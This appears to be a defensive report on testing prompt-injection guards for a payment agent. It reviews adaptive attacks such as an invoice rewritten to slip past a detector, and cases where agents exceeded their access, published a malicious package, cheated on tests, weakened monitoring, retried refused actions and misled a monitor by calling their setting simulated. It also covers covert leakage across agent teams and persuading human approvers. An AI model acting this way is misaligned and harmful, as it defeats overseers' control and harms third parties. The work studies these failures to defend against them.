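Adaptive testing in 2025 broke many published injection defences, but none of them were system-level designs, which limit what an agent may do instead of trying to recognise bad text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four such designs and six other defences. It starts with known attacks and ranks them by success rate. A language model uses the ranking to suggest why some attacks failed and writes a new one, which AutoDojo tries on the defended agent. After six rounds, AutoDojo keeps the best new attack. Its only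 feedback is whether each attempt worked, which is all a real outsider might have.

The table shows the results on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks. The first three columns of figures are for GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Standard attack succeeded | AutoDojo's attack succeeded | AutoDojo's highest rate on any of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
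| PIGuard (detector) | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 9.0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

DRIFT plans the agent's tool calls from the user's request and has a model judge any departures from that plan. ROPE, which some of the same researchers built, blocks sensitive arguments whose values come from untrusted content. ROPE and CaMeL, the two designs that track where data came from, held up best, though CaMeL completed the least work.

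One of PIGuard's failures matters for the accounts agent. AutoDojo rewrote a planted instruction as an ordinary-looking bill with a new payee account. PIGuard passed it unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker.

The wording of the user's request also affected how often attacks succeeded. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, but 17.3% when the request specified everything. For Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the rate was at most 11% for every type of request. The accounts department's form, which names the supplier and the maximum amount, should therefore help even if part of the guard fails.

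AutoDojo must produce new text, so it sometimes does worse than the standard attack. A real attacker would use whichever worked better. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed the attacks on Progent and DRIFT using a cheaper supporting model than the one in the final test, so a determined attacker might do better. They report no confidence intervals, but CaMeL's 1.8% is 7 successful attacks in 389 cases, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.9% to 3.7%. All seven were in the travel tasks, where the rate was 5%.

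Results also change with the workload and with who runs the test. Progent lowered GPT-4o-mini's task completion by only 3.5 percentage points on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn it cut completion from 46.7% to 6.7%. When Li and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 28% and 36% of the time on two models, far more often than in Ma and colleagues' test, and CaMeL also completed more tasks. The two teams used different models and attacks, and Li and colleagues report results for the group of attacks that succeeded most often, so neither team's results are a fixed property of CaMeL.

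AutoDojo changes the wording of a text in a fixed place within a single session. A guard whose labels don't depend on wording should do well on such a test, even if it loses those labels when the agent saves a note. For the accounts agent, an adaptive test should also search over routes by varying the channel the text arrives on, the tools that handle it and the number of sessions before the agent uses it. The test should count a success whenever outside text gets a trusted label, even if no payment follows.

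## Judging whether the guard holds as agents grow more capable

A test score applies to one guard paired with one model, and that model may soon change. In September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI moved them to a newer version of their model partway through the work, according to its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

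The table shows which of a guard's assumptions still hold, and which need testing again, when the agent becomes more capable or when an attacker uses a more capable model to write false invoices.

| What the guard relies on | Effect of greater capability | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing labels by fixed rules | None | The same labels and rules produce different decisions |
| Labels from authenticated channels | None, unless someone breaks into the channel or steals its keys | A value labelled as registry data has no matching registry entry |
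| A complete list of routes | The agent finds more of the routes that the builder missed | The bank statement shows a payment that the guard's log doesn't |
| Software without exploitable flaws | The agent or attacker finds more of the flaws | The agent reaches a file or network address that the sandbox should block |
| Content classifiers | False text looks more like genuine text, and excuses sound better | The verdict changes when a tester removes the agent's explanation |
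| Inferred provenance | Rewording hides more origins | In samples with known origins, more untrusted values get a trusted label |
| Human confirmation | The agent argues its case more persuasively | Clerks approve false requests that a tester has planted |
| A leakage limit for each agent | Larger teams multiply the total | The total for all agents exceeds what the secret can tolerate |
| An agent that stops when refused | Differs between models, in no clear order | The log shows several variations on a refused call |

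### What a stronger model can't change

The guard compares "untrusted" with "trusted" the same way whichever model requested the payment. The wording of the request isn't part of the comparison, so a better-worded request makes no difference.

Louck's analysis in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* shows that this leaves an attack that starts from untrusted data in memory only three ways to succeed: forging an origin label, compromising two independent trusted parties, or taking over the channel through which the user approves actions. Paraphrasing the data any number of times doesn't help.

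But the labels, the trusted parties and the approval channel all depend on software or people, so the agent's capability matters there. Louck recommends authenticating each channel, for example with signed tool responses, and raising an alarm if a source's claimed origin stops matching its authenticated identity. A builder can also require more than two independent confirmations, though this means asking for them more often.

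### Routes that nobody listed

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 found a disposable email service, registered an account and published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials that one of them had leaked to get into a security company's database.

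This happened without a sandbox escape because the isolation the testers relied on wasn't in place. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, which gave the models plenty of time to detect this. One of the four incidents took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

These models were carrying out cyberattack exercises without the usual safeguards, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often an accounts agent would look for a way out. The lesson about the list of routes applies more readily. An agent that works for a day on a blocked task tries far more routes than a reviewer does in an afternoon, so the reviewer should test each claimed barrier using the agent's own account rather than rely on the configuration file.

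### Checks that read text

Fei and colleagues' text-only bound implies that a check on wording loses power as forged records become more like genuine ones. They didn't measure how quickly forgeries improve, so the trend is an inference, though a fairly safe one for invoices, where a forger may need to change only the account number.

An agent's reasoning can also mislead a classifier that reads it. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this claim as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

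Removing the reasoning isn't a complete fix. In another of the incidents, the same monitor flagged nothing in the tool calls and results. It would have caught the attack only because the model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it. A tester can run the classifier with and without the reasoning and count a flag from either run.

Inferred provenance has a similar weakness. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Some agents could read a teammate's cheat in a shared record, and many of them then cheated too. In the experiment where Vaid checked, every agent that cheated had written original code. The method had spread without the text, so a guard that searches for shared strings could easily miss it. Vaid didn't test provenance tools, so we don't know how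 often they would miss this kind of spread.

### Large teams of agents

The Navier–Stokes work shows how large a team of agents can be. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked for about 88 hours and sent 2.7 million messages. The team averaged about 8.5 messages per second, but each agent averaged only about one every 20 minutes.

If every message could carry one hidden bit to an outsider, a single agent would need about 83 hours to leak a 256-bit key, while the whole team could do it in 30 seconds. Rare mistakes also add up, so a guard that mislabels one call in 100,000 would make about 27 mistakes in 2.7 million calls.

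This calculation describes a hypothetical guard. The messages went between agents in a system that OpenAI says it monitored and isolated, and nothing suggests that they leaked anything. Company representatives said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, so few firms or attackers will run one soon. But even at a much smaller scale, a leakage limit that a firm sets for ten agents is wrong for a hundred.

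A large team also passes more data through summaries. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to combine the most useful findings from different groups and put the results into later prompts. That was sensible for mathematics, but in a firm the same step would be a write-then-read loop across many agents, and one unlabelled summary could launder a stranger's text for all of them. Chinaei's guard covers a single agent, with delegation between agents left to future work, so its results don't carry over to a team.

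### Human approval under persuasion

People are an unreliable check even when nobody is trying to persuade them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had approved everything automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

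*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares approval of every action, review by a model, and rules that the user writes in advance. The model reviewer sent 10 of 18 actions to the user, including all 7 that went beyond the assigned task. According to a summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), the study had 113 participants, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. The weak point was the users' decisions, since the reviewer had sent them all 7.

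An agent that argues for its request could make this worse. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems and humans tried to change views on British policy or raise money for a charity. On a 100-point scale of agreement, AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied its methods, it still led by 4.1 points. Measured against a neutral conversation, AI also raised more than three times as much money as professional canvassers did.

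The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better or worse than the coached debaters, so even a short message from a capable model can be as persuasive as one from an expert.

None of these people were approving an agent's actions. They had agreed to a conversation that typically lasted about 14 minutes, the AI was instructed to persuade them, and most topics were matters of opinion. A clerk approving an agent's action can look up an account number, and may spend only a few seconds on the prompt. We can therefore only infer that persuasion would weaken endorsement, and the size of the effect is unknown.

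People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). This suggests that asking clerks whether an agent has misled them would reveal little. A better test is to plant false requests among the real ones and count how many the clerks approve.

The approval screen can also leave the agent no room to argue. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes restating what the user asked for, tying the review to the exact action, showing what that action would achieve in combination with earlier ones, and making every claim checkable. For the accounts agent, the guard could write the whole screen itself:

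- You asked to pay this supplier up to €1,000.
- This request would send €940 to account 9927.
- That number came from an email that arrived today. The registry lists 4410.
- To confirm a new account, phone the supplier on the number in the registry.

The agent contributes no words to this screen, so it can't sway the clerk by writing a lot or writing well. The approval covers only that amount and account, and it lapses if either changes. An outsider can still phone or write to the clerk directly, which no screen can prevent.

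### What recent evidence shows about motive

How hard an agent tries to get past a guard depends on what it is trying to do. In its incidents, Anthropic found that the models were reckless in pursuit of the task and interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the exercise. This behavior fits an optimizing agent much better than an adversarial one. So does the behavior of the OpenAI agents that took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken monitoring.

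The assessment comes from the company that built the models, and the evaluation group METR is investigating the same incidents independently. When questioned afterwards, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Four incidents also can't rule out that a model would work against its guard, especially since a model that did so competently would try to leave no trace.

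An agent can put pressure on a guard just by being reckless. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and the model often responded to a block by trying something similar. These variations were simple, and the classifier usually blocked them too. A provenance guard with one unlabelled storage route might miss an equally simple variation, such as saving a number in a note and reading it back.

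More capable models don't always behave worse. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. In tests of whether a model would try to leave its sandbox, the rates ranged from 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to zero for Mythos 5.1. The models took severely harmful actions only when they had written that the situation was in some way fake. They were right in these tests, so the figures may not predict behaviour in a real office.

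Training seems to matter more than general ability. No production model carried out a simulated attack based on another company's incident. Anthropic had deliberately trained one version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged cheating, and that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

Vaid's 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, show that other agents' behaviour also affects whether an agent cheats. A model that cheated 7% of the time when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. When the record contained only honest work, it cheated 4% of the time. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

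Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. But when the record contained an accepted cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

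Vaid studied programming tasks with an impossible test, and usually planted the first cheat. No one has shown that agents copy each other's ways around a provenance guard. If they do, each agent could learn from a shared log of refused calls what the others had tried, and a laundered payment that went through would look like an approved method. The guard should therefore keep its log where no agent can read it, and remove successful workarounds from shared notes as soon as someone finds them.

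The wording of a refusal may also affect whether an agent keeps looking for a way in. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation, but Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The accounts agent's uniform reply, "not available", hides whether a record exists, but an agent might mistake it for a technical fault and try another route. "Stop and ask the employee" would reveal no more and be harder to misread, though nobody has tested the two replies against each other.

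### Using capable AI to check the guard

The same abilities can help the builder. After the agents found the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI used its GPT-6 Astra model to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The translation took another 17 hours. The checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, so it doesn't depend on the model's honesty.

Louck argues on paper that the guard's rule holds at any size, but leaves a complete machine-checked proof to future work. A model that can formalise new mathematics could probably write that proof, though this assumes that its ability in mathematics carries over to software. The proof would cover only the rule, so someone would still have to confirm that the theorem matches what the firm needs, that the deployed code follows the rule, and that the labels are right.

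AI can also search for routes that people have missed. Anthropic first looked for its incidents with an AI-led search of about 141,000 transcripts, but left out a set from runs that also had internet access. It then scanned 481 million transcripts. A simple filter for signs such as public web addresses picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. A firm could use the same two steps to look for payments, emails and file uploads that have no matching decision in the guard's log. It should plant a few known cases first to learn how many the search misses.

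Using a model to write tool contracts is more doubtful. It can draft hundreds quickly, but a missing restriction is easy to overlook, and a capable agent may find it. Fei and colleagues ran an agent under model-written policies that didn't mention the attacker's account but let the attacker's call through. The agent completed that call in 26 of 80 runs, and in none of the runs under policies that refused the call. A contract should therefore forbid whatever it doesn't mention, and a person should approve any line that lets an argument accept untrusted data.

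These tools also help attackers. Builders have an advantage because they can search the guard's code and fix the flaws they find before the agent goes into service, but only if they search before each change rather than after an incident.

### When to test again

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic's report assessed the risk from two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and argued that its conclusion also held for future models within a stated scope. A guard's specification can likewise state its scope by naming the model, tools, memory system and number of agents that its tests covered. If a change goes beyond that scope, the checks that depended on it need to be repeated.

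| Change | Checks to repeat | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, or new training for the old one | Adaptive attacks, attempts to get round a refusal, classifiers, inferred labels, planted approval requests and ordinary tasks | Proofs about label comparison, and scripted tests that use no model |
| A new tool, or a new version of one | The list of routes, the label of every returned field, the contract and the leakage count | Results for routes and fields that the new tool can't affect |
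| A new memory system, summarising model or summary prompt | Labels after storage, attacks spread over several sessions, and whether the guard still gets the user's own words | Tests within one session that store nothing |
| More agents, or a record that they share | The total leakage limit, shared refusal counts, labels on messages between agents, and whether workarounds spread | Scripted tests of a single call |
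| A new approval screen, or new people approving | Planted false requests | Everything that doesn't depend on endorsement |
| A change to the guard's code, rules or permissions | Scripted tests, proofs, the list of routes, and attempts to edit the guard from the agent's account | Only results that the change can't affect |
| Any sign of failure from the first table | The check for that row, and every check that relies on it | Nothing in that row until someone finds the cause |

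The summary prompt belongs in this table because it can affect how often a policy names the attacker's account. Fei and colleagues compared the prompts that different products use, looking at banking summaries that contained the attacker's account. The share of these summaries that led to a policy naming the account ranged from 3 of 20 with Gemini CLI's prompt to 9 of 11 with OpenHands's. They also fitted a statistical model to earlier results to predict how a new summarising model would behave. Its predictions were within ten percentage points in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, it predicted that 52% of the policies would name the attacker's account, and all 11 did. Earlier results are therefore a fair guide to a new model on average, but an attacker can exploit a case where the prediction is wrong.

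A good record in one setting doesn't exempt a model either. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in other researchers' tests, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

When the accounts agent gets a new model, fewer checks need repeating than for most agents. The guard still reads the account number from the registry, and the script that tries to pay an unlisted account gives the same result. The tests of saved ledger data, refusals and approvals must be repeated with the new model. Until they pass, the agent can prepare payments for an employee to make.
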